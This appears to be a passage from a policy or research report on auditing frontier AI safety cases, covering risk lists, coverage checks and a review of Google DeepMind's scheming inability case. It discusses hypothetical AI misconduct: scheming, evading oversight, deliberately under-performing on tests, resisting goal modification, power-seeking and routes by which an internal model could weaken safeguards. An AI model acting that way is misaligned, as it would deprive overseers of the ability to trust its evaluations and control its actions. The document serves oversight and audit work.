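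Coverage scores based on different lists are hard to compare. A safety case that ignored loss of control would miss a quarter of the EU's specified risks, but perhaps only one or two of the repository's 24 subdomains. A score of "96% coverage" therefore means little unless the auditor names the list.

Even the same word can refer to different risks. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model does not leak personal information from its training data, or that people are free from government surveillance. A developer could write an excellent chapter on privacy in the first sense that is of no use to a reader concerned about the second.

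### Which problems belong on a list

Some of the disagreement is about substance. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind has a threshold for it but calls research on its severe forms "nascent" and warns that the threshold may change substantially. The three US states leave it out, though not necessarily because legislators doubted the problem. Their definition covers only very large harms from a single incident, and manipulation will rarely cause harm in that form.

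A risk that few people have written about could still be serious. The preprint reports that more than 75% of the frameworks include the domain of AI system safety, but only 3% include the welfare of AI systems, meaning the possibility that their treatment matters morally. Some of the people who left welfare out may think it is not a real issue. Others were writing about a narrower subject, or had not thought of it. The percentages do not distinguish between these reasons.

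People can also agree that a problem is real but disagree about whether it belongs in an audit. Brundage and colleagues limit their list to risks where a company's action or inaction can be directly linked to harm, and exclude structural risks such as the gradual loss of human skills or a broad transformation of the economy. This limit is sensible for an auditor, who needs something in the company to examine, but harms to which every developer contributes a little may be left off every list.

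To test their four categories, Brundage and colleagues checked them against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car crashes, and those that did not cause very significant harm. This is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass, because a category as broad as "unintended system behavior" will fit almost any accident. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such databases rely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attract attention, and that they cannot include kinds of incident that have not happened yet.

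Ziosi and colleagues describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about frontier AI, which they attribute to the speed of technical change. They sort open problems into three types: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and a failure to implement agreed practice. But they attribute only one of the 15 open problems in their chapters on planning and identifying risks to a lack of consensus. That problem is how to judge whether safeguards work when so few have a track record. They attribute eight of the others to a conflict with established risk management and six to poor implementation.

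The paper studies how companies manage risk, so these numbers don't measure whether experts agree on which risks are real. They do suggest that resolving the scientific questions would not by itself produce a good list. For example, most organisations do not systematically write down the ways people could misuse their systems, which Ziosi and colleagues treat as a failure of practice.

Researchers who work on AI safety cases disagree about how much good the cases will do, but most agree that the method is unsettled. Buhl and colleagues say one remaining task is to build consensus on what makes a case adequate. Goemans and colleagues add that it is hard to claim any safety analysis is complete, because frontier models are so opaque and can do so many different things.

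### New problems and new names

The repository grew from about 770 categories of risk in August 2024 to more than 1,700 by December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Some of the additions come from older work, since five of the nine frameworks added in the last update date from 2023 or 2024. The total also counts categories as each document presents them, so one danger can appear many times under different names. The increase therefore doesn't measure how many new dangers researchers discovered in those 16 months.

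The problems themselves appear to be changing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues put AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf) in a separate category, and argue that the major regulations were written before companies deployed AI in this way. For example, an agent with access to a company's payment system can do harm that a chatbot from a few years ago could not.

Developers also rearrange their own lists. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and had issued three new versions by April 2026. The latest version moved misalignment from its own exploratory domain into one shared with AI research. Six months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covered both subjects in a chapter called "Loss of Control", the EU Code's name for the risk. An auditor who searched the report for the framework's name for this domain could easily think the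 company had dropped it.

Small changes to a list can also cause confusion. In the 2026 paper by Slattery and colleagues, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud and targeted manipulation. The repository's website reverses the two. If an auditor writes that a safety case "addresses 4.2", the reader has to know which version the auditor used. Eticas handles this by tying every audit to a numbered version of its taxonomy and redirecting old identifiers when it renames a risk.

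### Whether anyone can list hazards in advance

A conventional safety engineer might object to the idea of a standard list, because engineers usually find hazards by studying a particular system in a particular use. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each important quantity in a design. For a cooling pipe, the team would ask what could cause no flow, or less flow than intended, and what would happen next. The list of hazards comes out of this work, so nobody can write it before they know what the system is.

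The objection also applies fairly well to AI. A model used to translate restaurant menus poses different hazards from one that can edit its developer's training code, even if the underlying model is the same. A detailed list written for both uses would include items irrelevant to translation and might well miss something important about the model with access to the code.

Mature industries publish general principles for judging safety cases even though every installation is different, as Britain's nuclear regulator does. Nothing equivalent exists for advanced AI agents. The nuclear principles apply to a technology with a known use, such as running a power station, and so does UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. A frontier developer usually has to make a safety case for a model before its customers have decided how to use it, which is closer to making one for nuclear fission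 in general than for a particular reactor.

This last point seems correct, but it also weakens the original objection. If nobody knows how people will use a model, a HAZOP-style study of that model will also be incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues report that general-purpose systems strain methods that engineers developed for bounded, predictable ones. A general list is then one of the few ways to check for risks that the developer's own study missed. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends taxonomies to reduce blind spots, but warns that they can give a misleading sense of completeness when little empirical data supports them.

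The objection is much stronger against detailed lists than against broad ones. Any highly capable general-purpose model might help someone build a weapon, so a legislator can safely list that risk without knowing anything else about the model. But sabotage of training code is a serious sub-issue for a model that works inside an AI company and nearly irrelevant for one without such access. This may be partly why lawmakers have stopped at three or four broad risks. The EU Code tries to get the benefits of both approaches by combining its four specified risks with an open search for others, but the quality of that search depends heavily on the developer.

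### From a name to a test

Even if everyone agreed on a list, auditors would still have to decide how to assess each item, and two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same model.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues show this with a comparatively simple risk, the leaking of personal information. They map it to seven outside frameworks, including the EU AI Act, so there is little dispute that it belongs on a list. They then use published results from tests in which testers put email addresses into the context of an early version of GPT-4 and tried to get it to disclose them. The model disclosed none when simply asked. After seeing one example of a model disclosing such information, it disclosed the addresses 51% of the time, and after three examples, 84%.

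An auditor could report the average result (45%), the best or the worst. Eticas uses the worst, arguing that an average would hide how quickly the model's protection collapsed, and gives the model an E, its lowest grade. The firm also sets different limits for different kinds of leak. A disclosure rate of 51% falls in its second most severe band when the user supplied the information. The limits are stricter when the model recalls the information from its training data, because the people affected would have had no idea that they were exposed. The most severe band for that kind of leak starts at 30%, so it would include a rate of 51%.

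These choices are reasonable, but they are the firm's own, and it describes the limits as a first attempt. It keeps most of its other limits private as part of its business, so outsiders can check this example much more easily than the rest of the method. The taxonomy also lists a third way for personal information to leak, from one customer to another, but the entry has no test for it yet. That gap is visible in the entry, but an auditor who looked only at the name of the risk would miss it.

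Harmful manipulation is much harder to define. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes contexts, so that severe harm becomes more likely than it would be without generative AI. To test for this, a developer has to decide how large a change is substantial, which contexts count, how long the conversations should last, and whether paid volunteers respond as voters or officials would. Two developers could decide all of these differently and both truthfully write that they had assessed manipulation.

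The company's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a full section on manipulation, including independent external testing. However, its chapter on safeguards against misuse has parts on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm, but not on manipulation. There may be a good reason, such as the company judging that the model was not close to the threshold. Still, a reader who saw only a tick next to "manipulation" would not know that the report treats it differently from the other risks.

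European officials are still working out what evidence to use. At a July 2026 meeting of a taskforce for companies that have signed the Code, the EU's AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could help assess systemic risks and complement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information would probably help most with risks like manipulation, which was on the Code's list when it was published a year earlier. The effect of manipulation may build up over weeks of conversation with people who do not know that anyone is studying them.

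Companies can also measure the same risk against different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing a new model with human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model, or a competitor's model. If each company shows only that its model adds little to the risk from models already available, total risk can keep rising without any single safety case showing a large increase.

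### Who could keep the list

Legislators have the clearest authority to decide which risks developers must address. Because California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, developers also have one US list to follow. But updating that list would take a new law in each state, and if only one state changed its law, the lists would differ. California's annual review of its definitions does not cover this one.

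A regulator can work faster and draw on more expertise. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead drafting of the Code's safety chapter, and they finished in nine months. Academics, civil society groups, developers and the companies that build on their models also took part, according to Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Companies can use the Code to show compliance until European standards take effect, so responsibility for the list may move to standards bodies. Their record so far is not very reassuring. Ziosi and colleagues note that most existing risk management standards for AI were written for narrow systems, before frontier models appeared.

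Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would have the final say over its standards, and the body could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. They hope it could innovate as quickly as the private sector. They intend it mainly to keep auditing standards high, but it would also be well placed to maintain a list of sub-issues, because it would see where auditors disagreed about what an item meant. It would need protection from influence by the industry it depends on for expertise, and requiring government approval for every change could make it nearly as slow as a regulator.

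Developers know their own systems best and can revise a list of risks in weeks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Google DeepMind says it will review its framework at least once a year, including whether its risk domains need updating, and that its own corporate governance bodies will review the result. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because a company that struggles to make a convincing argument about some risk has a reason to redefine it or call it exploratory.

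Academic researchers are more independent. The MIT repository went through four versions in its first 16 months, and anyone can submit suggestions, but its team has no power over developers. New risks can also be slow to enter the repository, because it collects frameworks that cover a range of risks and excludes documents about a single one. A new danger described in its own paper would not be added until someone included it in a broader framework.

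Probably no single group should write the whole list. Legislators could set the broad risks, which change slowly, and have a standards board or regulator maintain the sub-issues under each one. Developers would then have to add the hazards specific to their own systems and explain why any listed item did not apply. The auditor would need to record the list's date as well as its title, because the board or regulator could add a sub-issue after a developer had finished its safety case.

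## Checking that every listed risk is addressed

In a coverage check, an auditor checks whether a claim in the safety case addresses each item on a list. No law or standard explains how to do this for frontier AI. The auditor can work from one fixed version of the list, split each item into parts, trace each part to a claim, record the result, and then search for hazards that the list lacks. This procedure shows which items have an argument to examine, but it doesn't assess the quality of those arguments.

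### Fixing the list

The auditor first records exactly which text the check will use, because copies of the same document can differ. Under the EU Code, for example, a company can skip external testing for a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. In the PDF of the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the company must consider known differences in the models' capabilities, propensities, safety mitigations, architecture and affordances (such as access to tools). The web copy in *AI Act Documents* omits architecture and affordances from that sentence. A company that gave an old model new tools might therefore seem to qualify under the web copy but not the PDF, although both also require that there be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased. Both copies have the same wording on loss of control,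 so a check of that item alone would give the same result with either.

The developer's documents also need dates. Going by the dates on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, version 2.0 of its framework was current when the company published its scheming safety case in May 2025, and two later versions have since replaced it. The EU Code requires signatories to keep a changelog with a version number, date and explanation for each change.

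The EU list consists of four specified risks, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a mandatory floor, and any others the developer identifies for its model. The auditor therefore needs the developer's list as well as the four specified risks. If the developer found no further risks, the auditor should examine how it searched before recording full coverage.

### Splitting each item into parts

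Most legal items are too broad to trace to a single claim. The EU Code's item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers both attacks and accidents for four kinds of hazard, so it has at least eight parts. The evidence can vary a lot from part to part. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, its own open-ended questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear hazards but not chemical ones, which outside testers covered. An auditor who treated the item as one risk could easily miss this difference.

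Listed risks can be split almost indefinitely, so the auditor needs a rule for when to stop. A sensible rule is to split an item if the answer could differ between its parts, and to stop when a single argument could settle the part. For example, self-replication and power-seeking should be separate because a model could be able to copy itself without tending to seek power. A separate entry for every pathogen would probably be excessive, unless the developer's safeguards differ between pathogens.

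Researchers who collect test results face the same mismatch between broad legal items and narrow evidence. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) links 19 public benchmarks to the Code's four specified risks. Because most benchmarks measure one specific behavior, it matches each benchmark to specific harms and then matches those harms to the legal risks. An auditor can also use harms as the parts of each legal risk. The scenarios that the Code requires for each systemic risk are another good source of parts, although the Code largely lets the company decide their number and detail.

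The auditor should write down the parts of each item before reading the safety case. Otherwise the auditor will tend to follow the developer's structure and may miss a part that the developer forgot. Where the wording of an item is unclear, the Code tells readers to interpret its appendix on risks in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm, which weighs against dropping a serious part on a technicality.

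### Tracing and recording

For each part, the auditor looks for a claim that addresses it. A claim as broad as "the model cannot cause severe harm" covers every risk on any list, so every part would pass. The auditor should therefore follow the argument down from the top and count a part as argued only if a more specific claim, with some evidence attached, addresses it.

Tracing would be much quicker if developers recorded the links themselves. Lee and colleagues propose software that links each identified risk to its controls and to the test results, and updates the links after every round of testing. They also propose a "validator" that government bodies or accredited third parties could use to examine whether a case is complete and consistent. Without such tools, the auditor has to search the text for each part under every name the developer might have used.

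Each part then gets one of five records:

- Argued: the case has a specific claim about the part, with reasoning and evidence.
- Excluded with a reason: the developer explains why the part does not apply, or why the argument does not depend on it.
- Covered in another document: the developer deals with the part elsewhere, for instance in a security policy.
- Only mentioned: the case names the part but makes no specific claim about it.
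- Missing: the auditor finds nothing.

The difference between "argued" and "only mentioned" matters most, because a developer can otherwise pass by writing a paragraph on each risk. For an exclusion, the auditor also needs to note the conditions it depends on. For example, "the model has no internet access" is a good reason only until the company adds a browsing tool. Before accepting that another document covers a part, the auditor has to open it and confirm that it concerns the same model with the same safeguards.

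A "missing" entry does not mean that the model is dangerous. The developer may have done the work without writing it down, so the auditor should ask before finishing the record. But the burden of proof is on the developer, so if it does not answer, the entry stays "missing".

### Searching in the other direction

So far the check can find only gaps in the safety case. To find gaps in the list, the auditor looks for a matching item for every hazard the developer discusses. The auditor reports any hazard without a match as unlisted, along with the developer's treatment of it, and whoever maintains the list can then consider adding it. This step takes little work because the developer has already analyzed the hazards, but it will not reveal hazards that both the developer and the lawmakers overlooked.

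Combinations of items are harder to check than single items. Four risks make only six pairs, but the 37 possible sources of systemic risk in the Code's appendix make 666, and nobody will write a claim about each pair. The auditor can narrow the search by looking for cases where one risk would disable a safeguard that the argument about another risk relies on. Suppose a developer argues that criminals cannot use its model for cyberattacks because a monitoring system will catch them. If the same model helps to maintain the monitoring system, a loss of control over the model would also undermine the argument about cyberattacks. The auditor might record both items as "argued", yet neither argument would deal with the two failures happening together.

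### An example: loss of control in a 2025 safety case

Google DeepMind's scheming inability case is a useful example because the company published its structure, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The top claim is that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that the text covers only severe harm through scheming by a model used inside the company.

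The claim has two supporting branches. In one, Google DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment. The company cites earlier research and its own threat analysis, and assumes that ordinary oversight prevents human employees from causing severe harm.

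The other branch concerns what the model can do. Google DeepMind argues from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient stealth or sufficient situational awareness. If severe harm requires both, lacking either is enough to rule it out. The company limited the argument to this generation of models and their immediate successors within four months.

The table below lists the EU Code's eight sources of loss of control. It splits deception into three because the Code's glossary defines it broadly, as any behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including evading oversight and deliberately under-performing in tests.

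| Part of the EU item | Closest match in the case | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | The top claim assumes it | Excluded with a reason |
| Self-reasoning | Claim that the model lacks situational awareness | Argued |
| Self-replication | "Self-proliferation", as an example of severe harm | Only mentioned |
| Self-improvement | No specific claim in either branch | Missing |
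| Deception by evading oversight | Claim that the model lacks stealth | Argued |
| Deception by under-performing in tests | A doubt that the company itself raises | Only mentioned |
| Deception for other purposes | "Persuasion", as an example of severe harm | Only mentioned |
| Resistance to goal modification | No specific claim in either branch | Missing |
| Power-seeking | No specific claim in either branch | Missing |
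| Autonomously creating or improving AI | Separate thresholds for AI research in the company's framework | Covered in another document |

This mapping is only an illustration. Google DeepMind published the case two months before the Code and did not write it to address the Code's list. The company has also moved on to newer models, publishing its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025 and now offering Gemini 4 Argon.

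Several of the entries are debatable. For example, the Code describes self-reasoning as a model's ability to reason about itself and its environment, and to know whether someone is evaluating it. Self-reasoning counts as argued because this description is very close to what Google DeepMind calls situational awareness, though a search for the Code's term might miss the match.

The company could fairly object to two of the "missing" entries, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. Both are tendencies, and the case assumes that the model has bad tendencies. If the model is unable to cause severe harm, it hardly matters whether it seeks power. One sentence saying so would move both entries to "excluded with a reason". The argument seems weaker for resistance to goal modification, since a model might resist openly, without stealth. The argument review would need to assess this.

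The last row shows why the auditor has to read the other document. Google DeepMind did assess Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability to do AI research, and judged that the model had not reached either of the company's lower-level thresholds. But it had no dedicated test for one of these thresholds, and inferred that the model had not reached it from the model's results on the other.

An "argued" entry can also lack a standard to judge it by. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk they cover. An auditor using that version would find an argument about stealth but no company rule on how much risk from a stealthy model is acceptable.

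The auditor can also search in the other direction, for hazards that the safety case covers but the list omits. Google DeepMind's analysis of threats covers a model that sabotages code, research or the company's decisions. The Code's loss of control item does not name sabotage, so the auditor would report it as an unlisted hazard. The outside reviewers could not tell whether the case was meant to include one combination of risks, in which a person misuses a model that is also scheming.

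A safety case for Argon would probably look quite different, because Google DeepMind monitors that model's reasoning and actions and stops it when necessary. The rows on deception and self-reasoning might lead to claims about how well the monitoring works instead of what the model cannot do.

### Why a percentage does not measure safety

A score computed from such a table depends on what the auditor counts as addressed and on whether the item is split into parts. Only two of the ten parts are argued, which gives 20%. Adding the exclusion and the part in another document gives 40%, and also counting parts that are only mentioned gives 70%. An auditor who had not split the item would report that the case addresses loss of control, which gives 100%.

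Even with an agreed way of counting, the score would not measure safety. Suppose a safety case addresses nine of ten listed risks, scoring 90%, but the tenth carries 60% of the expected harm (the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, summed over all ten risks). If the developer's safeguards removed all the expected harm from the other nine, 60% of the total would remain. If they removed half of it, 80% would remain. A second developer that removed all the expected harm from the tenth risk and ignored the rest would score only 10%, but would reduce total expected harm more than the first.

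Unlisted risks widen the gap between the coverage score and the share of expected harm that the case addresses. Suppose hazards outside the list carry half as much expected harm as those on it. For every 100 units of expected harm from listed risks, there are then 50 from unlisted ones. The nine items that the case addresses account for 40 of those 150 units, or about 27%. The coverage score is still 90% because it counts only listed risks.

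A developer can also raise the score without doing any safety work. If it persuades the auditor to split each of the nine addressed items in two, the case covers 18 of 19 items, or 95%.

Weighting the items by expected harm would help in principle, but the weights would have to come from estimates that the safety case is supposed to justify. Signatories to the EU Code already have to make such estimates, so an auditor can still use them to decide what to report first, putting the unaddressed parts of the worst risks at the top of the report and leaving out the percentage.

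A large set of test questions can still leave some entries on a required list untested. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks to the capabilities and propensities in the EU Code. They validated the method against human experts' labels for a sample of 597 questions. On average, about 93% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned two entries, the tendency to hallucinate and unreliable performance. None of the questions tested for evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

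The six benchmarks mostly tested general knowledge and reasoning, so the zeros do not mean that developers never test for these abilities. Google DeepMind, for example, has tested models for stealth. But a company that ran all six benchmarks could truthfully report testing its model on nearly 200,000 questions and still have no evidence about several of the main sources of loss of control.

The study's results also depended on its version of the list. Prandi and colleagues used 13 capabilities and nine propensities, but the published Code has 14 and ten. Their list had no entry for capabilities that could cause serious infringements of fundamental rights, so their check could not have found a gap there.

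### Written prompts in two other industries

Assessors in some other industries work from long lists without turning them into scores. Under UL 4600, the autonomous vehicle standard first published in 2020, the developer writes a safety case and an independent assessor examines it. The standard gives both of them long lists of prompts, which its principal author, Philip Koopman, has described as "did you think of that?" questions.

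Some prompts are mandatory. The developer can set aside a second group only if they are incompatible with the type of vehicle, and can omit a third group if it gives a rationale. The rest are suggestions. UL 4600 does not prescribe the argument, a number of test miles or a particular set of sensors. If a prompt concerns a sensor that fails in heavy rain, one company might argue that a different sensor takes over, and another that the vehicle pulls over and stops. The assessor has to find the argument in each case and judge whether it is acceptable.

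Levels like these would settle whether a company must consider all 37 possible sources of risk in the EU Code. A revised Code could require companies to consider some sources and let them omit others if they state a reason. The auditor would then know which omissions to report.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote its Safety Assessment Principles for its own inspectors, not as a design manual for operators. The operator has a legal duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and decides how to show that it has done so. The inspector compares the safety case with the principles relevant to the site, and examines it more closely where the hazard is greater.

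One principle calls for an effective process to identify all hazards that could affect the facility. Another lets the operator screen out hazards that make no significant contribution to the overall risk. This is similar to "excluded with a reason", but the principles also include a test for the reason. An AI developer that excluded a risk as insignificant would have no comparable figure to measure it against.

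The nuclear principles also include numerical targets. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, the total risk should be below one in 100,000 per year, and the objective is one in ten million. An operator that meets these targets must still make further improvements if they are reasonably practicable. Because the targets apply to the facility's total risk, an operator cannot meet them just by addressing each hazard on a list. Legislators have set no such target for frontier AI.

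### Marking yes or no, or giving a grade

The simplest way to mark an item is yes or no. Two auditors are more likely to agree on the answer, and a law can easily attach a penalty to a "no". But a thin argument and a thorough one both get a "yes", so a developer gains nothing from improving a case that already passes.

*A grading rubric* was an early proposal for something finer. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) assesses a developer's framework on seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F:

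- credibility: whether there is good reason to think the framework would keep risk acceptable
- robustness: whether it allows for mistakes and for new risks
- feasibility: whether the company can do what it promises
- compliance: whether its staff are likely to follow the framework
- empowerment: whether they have the resources and independence to do so
- transparency: whether outsiders can understand the commitments
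- external scrutiny: whether independent parties review the framework and its implementation.

These criteria have 21 more specific indicators, such as whether the framework has safety margins. The paper suggests three ways to produce the grades. Independent experts, ideally more than 20, could fill in a survey. Or they could take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades. The third option is for auditors to grade with access to confidential information and staff. This would take longer, but the auditors would learn much more about whether the company follows its framework.

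Grading has its own problems, most of which the paper acknowledges. Terms like "robustness" are hard to measure, graders may struggle to tell a C from a D, and few people have the expertise to grade. The rubric also gives every criterion equal weight. If an A is worth five points and an F zero, a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else averages 3.6, close to a B. The paper notes that such a framework would not deserve praise, and recommends against giving a single overall grade.

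Combining the two approaches would make sense for a safety case. The five records suit the coverage check, because whether a claim exists is mostly a factual question. Grades suit the parts that the auditor has marked "argued", once someone has examined the reasoning. A missing part should not be graded F, because good grades elsewhere could offset it in the average.

Later work has made the criteria more detailed. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, so the scores were low not only because a few companies lagged behind the others. The scores measure the quality of the written frameworks, not the safety of the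 models, and the totals depend on how the researchers weighted the criteria.

Lawmakers have not adopted grades. The Illinois auditor's finding on whether the developer has "substantially complied" amounts to a yes or no with exceptions. The Act does not prevent an auditor from attaching a more detailed record, which would fit naturally in the required description of the audit's method.

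## Testing whether the argument for each risk holds

A coverage check shows which risks a safety case includes arguments about. In an argument review, the auditor examines each of those arguments for reasons it might fail. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case on scheming does well in a coverage check on stealth and situational awareness because it has a specific argument about each. Six outside reviewers tested whether those arguments hold and published their results in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

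### How the reviewers worked

Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, for a combined total of roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. Mary Phuong, the case's lead author, clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

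They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with John Rushby. It has three stages. The first is to build the positive case, in which every step follows logically and the evidence is strong enough to rely on. The second is to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step, and try to answer each one. The third is to assess the remaining doubts and decide whether to accept them. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt is left that could change the decision. This standard is demanding because a single unanswered defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top one.

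The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing them, to avoid groupthink. Many of the problems they later analysed in detail were already in these notes, and the more experienced reviewers had spotted more of them. They write that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on those grounds and asked for the missing information before doing anything else. An auditor with a limited budget should probably work that way.

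### What the case is for and what it claims

A reviewer needs to know which decision a safety case supports, since a research paper and the basis for a product release should be held to different standards. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the scheming case, but the reviewers were still unsure which decision the case supported. They thought of 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation, and chose to review the document as if a deployment depended on it. A coverage check would give the same result whatever the purpose, because the document's claims stay the same.

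The scope was also unclear, because the top-level claim is broader than the text, which is mostly about scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would stop a model incapable of stealth whatever it was trying to do. The claim is also stronger in the diagram of the argument, which uses an unqualified "could not", than in the abstract, which calls the models "almost certainly incapable". An auditor who matched a list of risks to the diagram would credit the company with more than its text supports.

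The property that a developer claims may also be undefined. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case, and in another paper it left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not assess the claim without a definition, so they counted harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

Someone checking a safety case against a law has to compare such definitions closely. A developer could show that its model will never cause severe harm as the reviewers define it, without addressing an incident that kills 60 people, which is above the threshold of 50 in the three US state laws. An auditor who checks only whether the case includes a claim about loss of control would miss this gap.

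### The system, its setting and the time limit

A reviewer next needs a description of the system, which might be the model alone or the model together with its tools, memory, monitoring and the people who supervise it. Google DeepMind's paper had no such description, so the reviewers drew up their own, with eleven components. The company's tests mainly covered one of them, the language model.

This matters because the other components can supply what the model lacks. A model that could not work out on its own where it is running might find the answer in its instructions, or in notes saved from an earlier session. A coverage check would find a claim about situational awareness with test results attached, but it would not show that the system the company tested was different from the one it deployed.

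The description of the setting was just as vague. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products with billions of users. The case has no details about which teams would use the model, for which tasks, or under whose supervision.

The reviewers also questioned the case's four-month time limit, because the company would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities the case depends on. Planning, creativity and an understanding of what other people believe make a model more useful to customers but also better at deception. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to state what observed behavior would invalidate it.

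An inability argument of this kind may not last much longer. In *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind paper on planting realistic temptations to scheme in working codebases, researchers describe models as approaching the point where they may be capable of scheming. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks developers must be able to make about a model subverting its own developers:

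- training did not reward it
- strong tests found no tendency towards it
- the model never attempted it during internal use
- the company would detect any reasoning about it.

None of the four is a claim that the model lacks the ability. An auditor would need training records and logs of internal use, as well as test scores, to review them.

### How harm could arise, and how much rigor that calls for

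In the cases described so far, reviewers mostly read what the developer wrote. In the Google review, they also worked out independently how a model inside the company could cause severe harm, then compared their results with Google's own threat analysis. They developed four routes in detail. In two, a misaligned model or staff's overreliance on AI weakens safeguards, and a later model then causes the harm. In the other two, a model causes harm directly, either in pursuit of its own aims or because an employee gave it more access than it needed.

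Some of these routes require neither stealth nor situational awareness. A model that gets powerful access through an employee's mistake has less need to hide or to work out its surroundings. Even perfect tests of those two abilities would not rule such routes out, and a coverage check would miss any that were not on the list. The reviewers mostly rated the routes' plausibility between low and moderate, but they based these ratings on brainstorming and could not see the company's controls.

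The results help determine criticality, meaning how much rigor the case needs. Engineers usually base it on how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and whether anyone could control the situation once it began. Google DeepMind had not provided this analysis. The reviewers judged severity high, exposure substantial and control uncertain. In a car or an aircraft, that combination would trigger the strictest requirements, including a formal study of hazards, numerical targets and several independent kinds of evidence. A coverage check, by contrast, can record "argued" both for a risk that might take a website offline and for one that might kill thousands.

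### Searching each step for defeaters

To test the logic, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, wrote down every doubt they could find about each step, and then criticised each other's work. Their published list has 20 doubts, or "defeaters". Google DeepMind had raised ten of them itself, which is to its credit, but acknowledging them did not resolve them.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of defeater, and the scheming case has examples of each. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as an example of ordinary employees causing severe harm despite supervision. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself. For example, Google DeepMind compared the model with very few people, whose results varied a lot. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the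 evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim. For example, if the model deliberately did badly on the tests, its scores do not show what it is unable to do.

The same paper has a checklist of 19 questions for finding defeaters in arguments that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. The questions cover faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness, and the biases of whoever wrote the case. One is whether any step assumes the conclusion it is supposed to prove. Another is whether a key term keeps the same meaning throughout, since "uplift", for example, might have a stricter meaning at the top of an argument than lower down. To counter confirmation bias, developers should ask whether they picked a test too hard for the model, which would make a dangerous ability look absent.

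Several of these questions are also useful for risks other than cyberattacks. The reviewers of the scheming case found that "basic situational awareness" had no precise definition. They also found that one step was circular, because the tests were supposed to help show that the model couldn't scheme, but their results are reliable only if the model was not strategically holding back.

The reviewers also did not accept that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. A stealthy model without situational awareness might be given the information it needs, and an aware model without stealth might persuade people to trust it. The reviewers therefore wanted the company to show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one as it had planned.

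### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The demand for top human-level stealth also depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In its diagram, Google DeepMind labels the support for this claim "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for the examples and found a short paragraph containing an argument by analogy with human employees.

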